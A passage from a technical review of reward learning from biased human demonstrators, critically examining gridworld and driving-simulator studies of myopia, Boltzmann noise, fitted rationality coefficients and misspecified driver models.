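- **Extremal planning** looks for the best single moment of a trajectory instead of the best total.
- **Hyperbolic discounting** discounts the near future steeply and the far future gently.

### Results with exact inference

The random problems have ten states and two actions, and each action has two possible outcomes. Three states carry a reward, and each reward can take four values, so there are 64 candidate rewards and the log loss starts at ln 64 = 4.16. Chan and colleagues generated 20 such problems and simulated ten trajectories for each planner, candidate reward and starting state. They gave the learner the planner and its setting, and it updated on trajectories of 3, 15 or 30 steps.

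With enough data, every bias except prospect bias had at least one setting that gave a lower log loss than the rational planner. Many other settings made inference worse, especially extreme ones. At 30 steps, optimism with ω = 3.16 gave the best result, followed by illusion of control with n = 0.1 and Boltzmann noise with β = 10. The name "illusion of control" is misleading at n = 0.1, because a person who faces odds of 80 to 20 plans as if they were 53 to 47. Prospect bias is unusual because the person still plans perfectly, but for distorted rewards. This may be why it didn't help, but the experiment doesn't test this.

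The differences from the rational planner were highly significant (p < 0.001), but this is weak evidence that they generalise. The analysis covers 806,400 trajectories (nine planners × 20 problems × seven starting states × 64 rewards × ten repeats). With 806,372 degrees of freedom, it treats nearly every trajectory as an independent case, although there were only 20 different problems. Chan and colleagues also chose the best setting of each bias from the same data they used for the comparison, which slightly favours the biases.

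The gridworld, with its 25 candidate rewards, showed much the same pattern. For example, suppose one reward cell is worth 4 and the other is worth either 1 or 0. From some positions, a rational person detours around a hole to reach the 4 in both cases, so the learner cannot tell them apart. A myopic person with h = 5 heads for the smaller reward if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth 0.

An optimist's moves distinguish a different pair of rewards. Beside a hole, an optimist risks moving towards the first cell when the cells are worth 4 and 1, and towards the second when the values are swapped. A rational person steps away from the hole in both cases, so that move doesn't reveal which cell is worth more. A person with Boltzmann noise makes fewer mistakes when both rewards are 4 than when both are 1, because more is at stake, so the number of mistakes gives information about the size of the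 rewards.

### Why a bias can carry information

Chan and colleagues explain the effect through mutual information, which measures how much a policy π can tell the learner about the weights:

I(θ; π) = H(θ) − H(θ | π)

H(θ) is the entropy of the prior, which is the average log loss before any evidence. H(θ | π) is the average log loss that remains once the learner knows the person's whole policy. The difference between them, I, is the most that any inference method can reduce the average log loss. When several rewards have the same best policy, a rational planner's policy doesn't reveal which of them it is optimizing.

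A problem with one state and two actions is enough to prove that the loss can be total. The first action earns θ, a whole number from 1 to N, and the second earns nothing. A rational person always takes the first action, whatever θ is, so I = 0. A Boltzmann-rational person takes it with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−βθ))

which is different for every θ. A learner who knew this probability exactly could work out θ, so I = ln N, the highest value possible. N can be any size, so the advantage of the noisy person has no upper limit.

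In practice, the learner has to estimate the probability of the worse action from observed choices. At β = 1, the person takes the worse action 27% of the time if θ = 1 and 12% of the time if θ = 2, and several dozen choices will usually separate the two. But if θ = 9, the person takes the worse action about once in 8,100 choices, and if θ = 10, about once in 22,000. Telling those apart takes tens of thousands of choices. This fits the results on the random problems, where the biased planners' advantage grew with trajectory length.

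The proof shows that such problems exist, but it doesn't show that they are common. For a driver, we need to know how often different preferences lead to the same rational behaviour but different biased behaviour.

### The merge

In the driving simulator, Chan and colleagues tested only myopia. Their simulated driver uses model predictive control to plan 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, with each step lasting 0.1 seconds, and they treat the 7-step driver as rational. The driver tries to move into the right lane between two slower cars. Four candidate rewards differ only in the weight on keeping to the target speed, which is 0.5, 1, 2 or 4. The learner is given the horizon and has to infer the weight. In a separate test, they used continuous inverse optimal control to estimate all the weights from a demonstration.

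| Planning horizon | Log loss | Information gain | Cosine similarity | Normalised return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps (0.3 s) | 0.690 | 0.696 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 steps (0.5 s) | 0.824 | 0.562 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 steps (0.7 s) | 1.383 | 0.004 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The 3-step driver removed half of the learner's initial uncertainty, and the 7-step driver removed almost none. Chan and colleagues attribute the difference to the 3-step driver's more varied behaviour. The 7-step driver merged between the two cars at every weight on speed. The 3-step and 5-step drivers also merged when the weight was low, but left the road to overtake the car in front when it was high enough.

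This one manoeuvre appears to account for nearly all the information. The learner starts with a log loss of ln 4 = 1.386. Suppose it observes only whether the driver overtook, and two of the weights lead to overtaking and two to merging. Either observation then leaves two candidates, and the log loss falls to ln 2 = 0.693. That is a gain of 0.693, close to the reported gain of 0.696 at three steps.

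If the weights split one against three, the learner identifies the lone weight a quarter of the time and is left with three candidates otherwise. The average log loss is then

¼ × 0 + ¾ × ln 3 = 0.824

and the gain is 1.386 − 0.824 = 0.562. Both numbers match the reported results at five steps to three decimal places. At seven steps there is no split, and the gain is close to zero.

The size of the effect therefore depends on which candidate weights the experimenters listed. Since overtaking needs a high weight, the even split at three steps means that the driver overtook at 2 and 4 and merged at 0.5 and 1. With four candidates between 0.5 and 1, the myopic driver would probably have merged every time and revealed as little as the 7-step one. A longer list would also make the result look weaker, because one yes-or-no observation can reduce uncertainty by at most ln 2, which is half of the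 initial uncertainty with four candidates but only a tenth with 1,000.

The cosine similarities seem to support the finding independently, but a difference in manoeuvre cannot explain the gap between 0.999 and 0.350. Chan and colleagues ran continuous inverse optimal control only at a speed weight of 1, so each value comes from a single demonstration, and at that weight the 3-step and 7-step drivers both merged. The search also started at the true weights, so a high cosine similarity shows only that it stayed near them, not that it could have found them from another starting point.

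The gap matters less for driving than it appears to. A cosine similarity of 0.350 means the learned weights point about 70 degrees away from the true ones. But a car that followed the learned weights achieved 86% of the possible improvement over driving straight at constant speed.

### Limits of the driving result

The simulated drivers make no random errors, so Chan and colleagues had to invent the spread of the normal distribution around each trajectory. If the four weights produce even slightly different trajectories, a learner with perfect measurements could identify the weight at any horizon, and the mutual information would be ln 4 for all three drivers. The 7-step driver's trajectories were similar, but nothing indicates that they were identical, so the learner may have failed to separate them only because the spread was too wide. Anyone who repeats the test should report the log loss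 for several spreads.

A driver who looks 0.7 seconds ahead is also a doubtful example of rationality. *Optimal Cost Design for Model Predictive Control* (Jain, Chan and colleagues, 2021) uses a simulator from the same source and describes a 5-step planner as myopic for a 15-step task. In one scene, where a car comes up behind a slower one, the best trajectory changes lanes and keeps its speed. The 5-step planner slows down and stays in its lane, because its horizon includes the cost of crossing the lane line but not the later benefit. Giving the planner a different cost function, chosen to compensate for its faults, reduced the true cost of its driving by 86%.

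In that scene, myopia keeps the driver in the lane, whereas in the merge it leads the driver to overtake. That difference could reverse the finding. A far-sighted driver who cared about speed would change lanes, and one who didn't would stay, so the learner could tell them apart. A myopic driver might stay whether or not it cared about speed. Jain and colleagues did not vary the driver's preferences, so this remains a prediction, but it would be easy to test.

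The planning method in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* would give the merging test a driver who is much closer to rational. Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018) argue that a car has to reason about other drivers several seconds ahead. Their planner works out the next half second in detail and adds an estimate of the value of the following seconds. They get this estimate by solving a simplified model of the road in advance, on a grid, with a five-second horizon.

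The scenes also need to vary. They could follow those in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (2017), in which a simulated car teaches people its driving style. The road has three lanes and one other car, whose starting lane, speed, and distance ahead or behind vary. Averaging over such a set would show whether myopia usually reveals more about a driver or only does so in certain scenes.

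In the one merge tested by a paper that covered both gridworlds and driving, a more short-sighted driver revealed more than a less short-sighted one under the chosen observation model. The general claim that a biased driver reveals more than a rational one is still untested in driving, because the experiment had no truly rational driver and a single scene can't show how the effect varies. Optimism, Boltzmann noise and the other biases have not yet been tested in driving.

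Most of Chan and colleagues' evidence comes from the random problems and the gridworld, and they ask for tests in more realistic domains. They present their work as an analysis rather than a practical method, since a learner needs a precise model of the person's bias to benefit from that bias. They also accept that a rational person is the better demonstrator if the learner only has to copy the behaviour. Knowing the reward becomes important when the learner has to act in new surroundings or control a machine that moves differently.

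### Later driving studies

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the comparison on a road. Two later studies of biased drivers come close.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, analysed 47 people who overtook traffic on a three-lane road in highway-env. Their method learns one reward for each person, and policies that add up this reward over 2.4 to 4.8 seconds and estimate the value of anything later. It then estimates which planning depth fits each situation. On episodes not used for training, it predicted 71.8% of people's actions, compared with 62.9% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight.

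Among the single depths, the shortest one tested, 2.4 seconds, fitted best, so people's real foresight may be shorter still. But 2.4 seconds is more than three times the horizon of the "rational" driver in the merge. Kim and colleagues also found that the deeper policies fitted better when there was a car ahead. A learner that assumes one fixed horizon, as in the merge, would miss this. We can't tell from the study whether limited foresight made people's driving more informative, because nobody knows their true rewards.

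*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in both a gridworld and a driving simulator. The researchers simulated drivers who plan around only some nearby objects, and tried to infer from the driving which objects each driver tends to ignore. The gridworld contained parked cars, traffic cones and ice, and the calculation was exact. With 1,000 simulated drivers and 125 trajectories from each, the method recovered the biases about cones and ice well, but not the bias about parked cars. Hitting a parked car loses the driver 100 points, so the car's importance to the plan tends to outweigh the bias.

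Banerjee and colleagues then tested the method in GPUDrive, using ten traffic scenes recorded by Waymo and 215 simulated drivers. Twelve minutes of driving from each driver were enough to recover three biases about how other vehicles move. In both settings the method was given the reward and inferred the bias, the reverse of the problem Chan and colleagues studied. A learner in a real car would have to infer both from the same driving, which Banerjee and colleagues leave to future work.

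### People who try to be informative

Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act irrationally, for instance myopically, when they demonstrate. In the merge, this would mean teaching drivers to overtake by leaving the road. A milder alternative is to ask people to make their preferences clear. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that a person who wants to help a learner may do better by accepting less reward on some action to convey more about the goal.

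People do this without training. In a study from 2016, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, had 58 people cross a grid with tiles of three colours, each either safe or worth −2 points. One group simply did the task. The researchers told the other group that a partner would watch their moves and then use what they had learned on a different grid. A demonstrator of this kind chooses the trajectory τ with probability

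P_show(τ | θ) ∝ P(θ | τ)^α

where P(θ | τ) is the belief of an observer who assumes ordinary behaviour, and α sets how strongly the demonstrator favours clear trajectories. The formula predicts detours across safe tiles and even loops between them. The group that was showing the task revisited cells 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the other group.

A standard learning algorithm recovered the true reward better from people who were showing the task than from people who were only doing it. The algorithm assumed that everyone was only doing the task, so unlike the learner of Chan and colleagues, it benefited from the unusual behaviour without a correct model of it. The two groups earned about the same number of points because people didn't lose points for crossing safe tiles. On a road, a driver who exaggerates a preference loses time and affects other traffic, so people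 may exaggerate less. There appears to be no driving version of this experiment.

A learner can also tell people what to clarify. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people first demonstrate without guidance, and the learner then directs their attention to features that those demonstrations left unclear. It assigns a high rationality coefficient to those features in the new demonstrations and a low one to the rest. In driving, the learner might ask for a second demonstration focused on the distance to other cars.

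*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives small examples in which a demonstrator who is still learning the task also reveals more about their preferences than a noisily rational one. Most volunteers are new to the simulator, so their early attempts may be worth keeping, provided the reward-learning algorithm models how the drivers improve.

Theory also suggests that several biased demonstrators can reveal more about a reward than one can. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024), earlier work showed that people who share a reward but plan over different horizons can identify it up to a constant, if the learner knows their discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) finds that adding imperfect demonstrators to a perfect one can greatly shrink the set of possible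 rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) gives a condition under which adding another imperfect demonstrator narrows the set even when none is perfect. These results require demonstrators who share the same reward. An experimenter can ensure this by assigning the reward, but cannot assume it of drivers in ordinary traffic.

A test with human drivers would not need much new equipment. Participants in the user study in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) teach a learner in both a gridworld and a driving environment. In the driving rounds, they choose their own weights for three lanes, a collision and a patch of dirt, then demonstrate actions until the learner has enough demonstrations. The study compares rules for when to stop, but asking half of the participants to drive normally and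 the other half to make their weights clear would turn it into a driving version of the experiment by Ho and colleagues.

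## Checking what a wrong model of the driver costs

A biased driver can help a reward learner only if the learner has the right model of the bias, and nobody has an exact model of how people drive. Gridworld experiments support three claims about the cost of a wrong model:

- Treating a biased person as merely noisy can be worse than learning nothing from them.
- Overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it, and fitting β to data helps.
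- The error in the learned reward grows in proportion to the error in the model.

The teams that made the claims about bias and β each ran a small driving test. The evidence for proportional error includes a continuous control task but no driving test.

### Treating a biased driver as merely noisy

Chan and colleagues compared a learner that had the true model of each bias with one that always assumed a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 10. In their random problems, the wrong assumption raised the log loss by much more than the loss differed between biases. They conclude that a learner with the wrong model can do worse than if it had kept its prior.

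A learner can end up with a higher log loss than if it had kept its prior, because log loss has no upper limit. In the random problems, a learner that keeps its prior has a log loss of 4.16. A learner that becomes confident in a wrong reward and gives the true one a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a log loss of 6.91.

In the icy gridworld, for example, a person who plans at most four steps ahead sees only the reward at the bottom of the map and heads for it, whatever the top reward is worth. The learner assumes the person is noisily rational. Such a person would head for the bottom reward only if it were not much smaller than the top one, so the learner infers that it isn't. If the top reward is much larger, each demonstration makes the learner more confident in this wrong conclusion.

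Chan and colleagues repeated the comparison in the car environment and report that the wrong model "greatly harms" inference there too. They show the result in a chart but give no figures in the text. They describe a learner that knows the driver's planning horizon, so it is unclear how they computed a Boltzmann-rational model for continuous controls. The harm therefore carried over to driving in a paper that ran both settings, but its size is uncertain, and the merge is the only driving scene they describe. They also don't say whether the learner did worse than its prior in the car environment, so the stronger claim, that ignoring the driver would be better, remains unconfirmed there.

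A perfect model may not be necessary. In the random problems, learners that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often had a lower log loss than learners that assumed Boltzmann noise. The same was true of learners that confused the two forms of myopia, a short horizon and a low discount factor. Chan and colleagues report no such test with the car.

Their figures for the merge suggest that the strength of the bias could matter more there. The figures fit a 3-step driver who overtakes at speed weights of 2 and 4, and a 5-step driver who overtakes only at 4. Suppose the driver plans three steps ahead but the learner assumes five. When a driver with a weight of 2 overtakes, the learner concludes that the weight is 4. If the driver merges, the learner is left with three equally likely weights, for a log loss of ln 3. The average over the four weights is

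¼ (ln 3 + ln 3 + L + 0)

where L is the log loss at a weight of 2. This exceeds the prior's 1.386 if the learner leaves the true weight of 2 with a probability below 3.5%. A learner with the right type of bias could then still do worse than its prior, because a small error in the horizon changes which manoeuvre it expects. The test would be easy to run, since only the learner's assumed horizon has to change.

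Approximate planning can also hide the benefit of a better model. Chan and colleagues cite earlier work by Shah and colleagues, who gained little from modelling biases and blamed a learned planner that was more brittle than exact planning. A driving experiment could find no benefit for the same reason.

### Overestimating β

The two-trajectory example shows why trusting the person too much is dangerous. Under the true reward, one trajectory scores one point higher than the other. The person's real β is 1, so they pick the wrong one 27% of the time. The learner starts with a belief of 0.5 in each candidate reward and sees one answer.

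| β the learner assumes | Belief in the true reward after a correct answer | Belief in the true reward after a mistake | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.550 | 0.450 | 0.652 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.582 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 1.351 |

The prior has a log loss of 0.693. A learner that assumes a β five times too low does slightly better than the prior, while one that assumes a β five times too high does much worse. When the learner assumes β = 5, one mistaken answer raises its belief in the wrong reward to 0.993, compared with 0.731 when it assumes β = 1.

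Ghosal and colleagues support this asymmetry with three propositions:

- If the person never makes a mistake, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate (one that makes the observed choices as probable as possible), whatever β the learner assumes.
- The learner's belief becomes more concentrated as the assumed β rises.
- If the person makes a mistake, the probability of that choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

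The last of these is easy to derive. Let Δ be the reward that the person lost by choosing c instead of the best option. The sum in the Boltzmann formula includes the best option, so

P(c | θ*, β) ≤ exp(−βΔ)

With Δ = 1, the limit is 0.37 at β = 1 and 0.007 at β = 5.

The proposition about a perfect person is too strong. Suppose two options are worth 1 and 0.9 under the true reward, and 1 and 0 under a rival reward. A perfect person picks the first option. At an assumed β of 1, that choice has a probability of 0.525 under the true reward and 0.731 under the rival, so the rival fits the choice better. But both rewards rank the options in the same order, so the error may not change behaviour. This may help explain why underestimating β raised the parameter error in their gridworld but not the regret.

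### Fitting β to the person

Instead of assuming a value, Ghosal and colleagues estimate β in a calibration phase. They give the person a known reward r, ask for feedback that follows it, and choose the β that makes this feedback most probable. For each choice c, the quantity to maximise is

β·r(c) − log Σ exp(β·r(c′))

where the sum runs over the options c′, and the program adds up the results for all the calibration choices. If each question compares two trajectories that differ by one point, and the person answers 15 out of 20 correctly, the estimate is ln(15/5) = 1.10. If they answer all 20 correctly, there is no finite estimate, so the questions have to be hard enough to produce some mistakes.

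In their experiments, the simulated person gave five pieces of feedback on each of four known rewards. The resulting estimates of β were off by about 0.05 on average. The learner then had to infer an unknown reward in the 10 by 10 coloured grid from five pieces of feedback.

When the person was Boltzmann-rational, fitting β worked almost as well as knowing it. Using the default of β = 1 led to much higher regret when the person was noisier than β = 1 implies, but did little harm when the person was less noisy.

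Fitting β also helped with some simulated people who were not Boltzmann-rational. Ghosal and colleagues simulated myopia, extremal planning and optimism, as defined by Chan and colleagues, and added Boltzmann noise with β = 1. Fitting reduced regret under myopia and extremal planning, although a learner with the true model of the bias often did much better. With myopic demonstrations, lowering the default β to 0.5 brought performance closer to that of the fitted β, and raising it to 5 made performance worse.

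They also simulated a person who was both myopic and an extremal planner. Regret was 0.37 ± 0.12 with the default β, 0.11 ± 0.08 with a fitted β, and 0.05 ± 0.10 with the true model. If these margins are standard errors, as elsewhere in the paper, fitting β probably reduced regret, but it is unclear whether using the true model reduced it further.

Fitting β did not help when the person was optimistic, and regret rose as the bias grew stronger. To find out why, Ghosal and colleagues computed the best β for unlimited demonstrations. For a myopic person, the best β was nearly the same whatever the reward, so a value from calibration carried over to a new reward, but for an optimist it varied with the reward. When optimism or pessimism was extreme, the Boltzmann model could not reproduce the person's behaviour well with any reward.

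A good fit to behaviour was not enough to identify the reward either. With a discount factor of 0.1, the Boltzmann model matched the myopic person's behaviour closely, but about equally well for every candidate reward. This matters for studies of real drivers, where accuracy in predicting behaviour is often the only available measure of success.

### The driving test of fitted β

Ghosal and colleagues devote one paragraph of an appendix to the test in their three-lane car simulator, which has crash and lane features. They report that fitting β improved reward learning from feedback biased by myopia and by extremal planning, the two biases for which it had worked in the gridworld.

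The text gives no effect sizes and leaves out the planner, the behaviour of the other vehicles, the number of rewards tested and whether the car's motion is continuous. The paper ran both settings and supports the benefit of fitting β, but its driving simulator may have been close to a gridworld with lanes, and readers cannot tell whether the benefit shrank there.

The driving test leaves out optimism, the bias for which fitting failed in the gridworld. It also doesn't compare a β that is too high with one that is too low, so that asymmetry is untested in driving. An experimenter could test it by running the same learner on the same drives with assumed β values from a tenth to ten times the fitted one. The range should include the settings that existing methods use, such as Chan and colleagues' β of 10,000, which would be an extreme overestimate for most human drivers.

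Calibration seems feasible with human drivers. Ghosal and colleagues cite work by Schrum and colleagues in which a similar approach succeeded with people in a driving simulator, although it was used to imitate them rather than to learn a reward. Fitting β also helped with human demonstrations in Ghosal and colleagues' own small user study, which used the gridworld.

### Whether a small modelling error stays small

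Even a fitted model is never exactly right, so it matters how quickly the error in the inferred reward grows with the error in the model. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging one about this. The paper measures the model's error by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the person's true policy, which is the average extra log loss from predicting the person's actions with the model instead of that policy. It measures the reward error as the squared distance between the inferred and true reward parameters, ‖θ̂ − θ*‖².

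The discouraging theorem applies to any problem with continuous actions. For any assumed model, any finite set of demonstrations and any ε > 0, there is a possible person whose policy differs from the model by less than ε in every state and for every reward. Yet the squared distance between that person's true weights and the ones the learner infers is more than half the largest possible squared distance between two weight vectors.

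The proof constructs this person by adding narrow spikes of probability around the exact actions in the data, but only under the true reward. The spikes can be so thin that they hardly change the policy as a whole. They are possible with continuous steering and acceleration but not in a grid with four moves, so a gridworld experiment cannot reveal the danger the theorem describes.

Real drivers are unlikely to behave this way. They would have to strongly favour one steering angle over another a tiny fraction of a degree away, and only at the moments in the demonstration. The spikes also contain little total probability, so most new demonstrations from the same person would fall outside them.

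The encouraging theorem assumes that the policies are strongly log-concave in the weights. This means that the log-probability of an action, as a function of θ, curves downwards everywhere with a strength of at least some constant c > 0. The bound is then

E‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c)·D

where D is the KL divergence at the true weights, averaged over the states the person visits.

With unlimited data, the bound has a short derivation. Let ℓ(θ) be the average log-probability that the assumed model gives to the person's actions under weights θ. The learner picks the θ̂ that maximises ℓ, so the curvature implies

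ℓ(θ*) ≤ ℓ(θ̂) − (c/2)‖θ̂ − θ*‖²

No model can predict the person's actions better on average than their own policy. If ℓ* is the average log-probability under that policy, then ℓ(θ̂) ≤ ℓ*, and

(c/2)‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ ℓ* − ℓ(θ*) = D

Hong and colleagues assume that both the person's policy and the model are log-concave, but this derivation needs only the model to be. That helps an experimenter, who chooses the model and can check its curvature. With the maximum-entropy model and a linear reward, c is at most the smallest variance of the trajectory features in any direction. If the plausible trajectories on a road hardly differ in some feature, c is close to zero and the bound allows almost any error in that feature's weight.

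The bound on the squared distance between the learned and true weights is proportional to the divergence, so halving the bound on the distance itself requires a divergence four times smaller.

Log-concavity can fail even in simple problems. Roughly, it requires that once an action starts to become less attractive as a weight rises, it never becomes more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a 3 by 3 grid in which moving up is best when the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. Roads with several possible manoeuvres could produce the same pattern if the best steering at some moment changes more than once as the weight on speed increases.

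For myopia, they also bound the divergence by the error in the discount factor:

D ≤ 2|A|·R_max·|γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

Here |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward, and γ̃ and γ* are the person's assumed and true discount factors. With five actions, rewards up to 4, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.90, the limit is 1,600, which is too loose to be useful. With continuous steering, the number of actions is infinite, so the limit gives no information.

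The experiments are more informative than these limits. In three 8 by 4 gridworlds, the unknown parameter was the reward at a goal beyond lava. The person could settle for a smaller reward on the way. Moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time. Hong and colleagues simulated people who underestimated this risk or were myopic, and computed the resulting reward errors exactly. Small divergences always came with small errors.

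They found the same in Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad with continuous thrust. The learner had to infer the pad's position from players who misjudged the effect of their engines or had not finished training. In a version with discrete controls, the team recorded ten people and trained a policy to imitate them. The reward error fell as the learner's model of the player was shifted from a near-optimal player towards this human policy.

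Lunar Lander involves continuous motion, as driving does, and some of its players made realistic mistakes. But each of these tests had only one unknown number, whereas a driving reward has several weights. The learner may compensate for a wrong model by trading one weight against another, for example by attributing late braking to a low weight on distance. Proportional error is therefore still untested in driving, and the Lunar Lander results are only indirect evidence for it.

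### Whether the two warnings conflict

Chan and colleagues found that the wrong model can ruin inference, while Hong and colleagues found that reward error shrinks smoothly as model error shrinks. These findings are compatible because the bound guarantees a small reward error only when the divergence is small, and a Boltzmann-rational model may describe a myopic person very poorly. A model with the right type of bias but slightly the wrong strength is usually much closer to the person's behavior, which fits Chan and colleagues' good results with such models.

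The measures also differ. Suppose the true parameter is 3.00 and the learner puts almost all its probability on 3.05. The squared error is only about 0.0025. But if the learner gives the true value a probability of 1 in 20,000, the log loss is 9.9, far worse than most priors would score. A driving experiment that reported only one of these measures could seem to support either paper, depending on which measure it reported.

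Overconfidence may also explain some of the harm that Chan and colleagues found. Their misspecified learner used β = 10 for every bias, and they do not report whether a lower or fitted value would have kept it above the prior. The two gridworld papers use different reward scales, so their β values are not directly comparable. A driving replication should include a third learner with a fitted β, to separate the harm from assuming the wrong type of bias from the harm from overconfidence.

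### Options the driver never considered

A model can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they didn't notice the cheaper one. A learner that assumes the shopper saw both infers that the shopper likes paying more.

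The test used four 20 by 20 gridworlds with lava. The simulated person gave the best demonstration from their own set of options, and the learner interpreted it using a different set. Regret is measured relative to a learner with the correct set, so a negative value means that the mistake helped.

| Options the learner assumes | Could the person choose the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
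| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.228 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.059 |

When the person could choose the best option, errors about the other options cancelled out on average. Freedman and colleagues prove that this must happen if the person would choose the same option from either set and the two sets are equally likely to be swapped.

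The worst results came when the person lacked the best option and the learner's set also omitted some options the person had rejected. The demonstration could then be the worst option in the learner's set, so the learner inferred the opposite of the true preference. But the average regret of 2.059 depends heavily on rare cases. Across the 24 trials, the median was zero, and one trial with a regret of 24.7 accounts for half the average.

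Freedman and colleagues suggest that the learner assume too many options rather than too few. This makes the worst case less likely but is not always safe. In another test, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the learner also considered one that avoided the lava by never reaching the goal. The regret was 0.666.

They leave more realistic environments to future work, but driving methods depend on the same assumption. The method of Huang and colleagues, for instance, compares each human trajectory with about 30 generated manoeuvres. If one of these manoeuvres is a lane change into a gap the driver didn't see, the learner may infer that the driver dislikes changing lanes.

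Banerjee and colleagues ran the closest test on a road, using simulated drivers who plan around only some nearby objects. In their driving gridworld, they recorded 100 trajectories from a driver who tended to ignore ice, then gave them to a standard reward learner that assumed the driver paid attention to everything. To make the task easier, they gave the learner the true reward and let it add bonuses for driving on ice. It could also fit β and the discount factor, as well as a rate of random actions.

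Even so, the learned policy was noisier than the driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The driver crossed two ice patches between the cones about equally often, but the learned policy used the first and largely avoided the second. Fitting β did not make up for a wrong model of what the driver noticed. The researchers picked this scene to show that such failures exist, so it is weak evidence of how common they are. In their GPUDrive experiment, they estimated the attention biases but did not repeat the comparison with a standard reward learner, so they showed the failure only in a gridworld.

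### Drivers who are still learning

Most reward learners assume a person's behaviour stays the same from one demonstration to the next. In a 5 by 5 gridworld with 25 candidate rewards, Giles and Chan simulated people who improved by trial and error. Even after 181 trajectories, a learner that treated them as already trained gave the true reward a probability only slightly above its 4% prior. Treating a trained person as a beginner was about as bad.

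An approximate model of how the simulated people improved was usually enough. One parameter, between 0 and 1, controlled how they learned from their results. When its true value was 0.5, the reward learner gave the true reward a probability of at least 20% for every assumed value from 0 to 0.8.

The half-trained players in Lunar Lander caused less trouble, perhaps because Hong and colleagues stopped their training at a fixed point. Each player's policy therefore stayed the same during the recordings. Neither paper included driving, but a volunteer in an unfamiliar simulator is more like the improving people in Giles and Chan's paper, whose earliest trajectories misled the learner most. Unless the learner models this improvement, an experimenter should let participants practise first and leave the practice drives out of the data.

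### Real drivers and risk

Studies of real people show that a model that accounts for risk can predict drivers better than one that assumes noisy rationality. The closest of these to reward learning, *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017), had ten people play a driving game in a commercial simulator. Its method infers each person's attitude to risk, on a range from indifference to considering only the worst case. It captured their driving more accurately than a model based on expected value, especially when their own car was in significant danger.

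In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) show why β alone cannot describe some of these choices. They asked 30 people online to imagine approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. Running a red light would cost $500, and stopping would mean a fine for a late return. When the light had only a 5% chance of turning red, most people chose to stop, even though accelerating was the better choice.

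A Boltzmann-rational model always gives the better option a probability of at least one half. If most people choose the worse one, the best it can do is set β to zero and predict a coin toss. Kwon and colleagues instead used cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics that distorts both rewards and probabilities. It turns the probability p of a loss into

w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

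For example, with δ = 0.7, a 5% chance counts as about 11%. The expected cost of running the light then rises from $25 to about $55, so a person facing a late fine of $40 would stop.

The researchers compared each model's predictions with the shares of people who stopped and accelerated. On a logarithmic scale where lower is better, the average error was −5.7 for prospect theory and −3.3 for the noisily rational model. The two models did equally well when the light was likely to turn red, because stopping was the better choice. These results come from a survey about a single decision with known rewards, so they test the model of the driver but not the reward a learner would infer.

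Evidence from real traffic supports the same conclusion. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios*, applied prospect theory to recorded merges at a roundabout. It predicted drivers' behaviour better than a rule based on the time to collision, and about as well as a neural network that needed much more training data. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey of driver models, describes related models in which drivers regulate the risk they feel. These matched recorded driving more closely than algorithms that only maximise efficiency. *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (2026) likewise describes the field as moving towards models of limited rationality and of how drivers respond to one another.

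These separate driving studies support building better models of people, but they don't measure how much error a wrong model causes in the learned reward. A risk-averse driver and a driver who puts a high weight on collisions may both stop at the light, and a learner can predict the stop correctly while confusing the two. To tell them apart, an experimenter could assign participants a reward in the simulator and vary the chance of a bad outcome while keeping its penalty fixed.

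People may also want a car to follow a different reward from the one that guides their own driving. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2018), participants drove in a simulator and later returned to try four driving styles as passengers. One was their own, although they didn't know it, and the others were an aggressive style, a defensive style and another participant's. They typically preferred a more defensive style than their own. Even if a learner had a perfect model of their driving and recovered the reward they drive by, a car that followed that reward would be too aggressive for them.

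## Checking which type of feedback teaches the most

A learner with a poor model of how people drive can ask for something other than driving. A passenger can compare two recorded manoeuvres or press a stop button without touching the wheel. Gridworld experiments support two claims about which type of feedback teaches a learner most:

- Demonstrations teach more when the learner gets only a few pieces of feedback, and comparisons can teach more when it gets a great many.
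- Comparisons teach more than demonstrations when the person is unreliable.

Two driving studies use several types of feedback, but their results mostly concern whether the types work at all and whether they can be combined.

### One formula for every type

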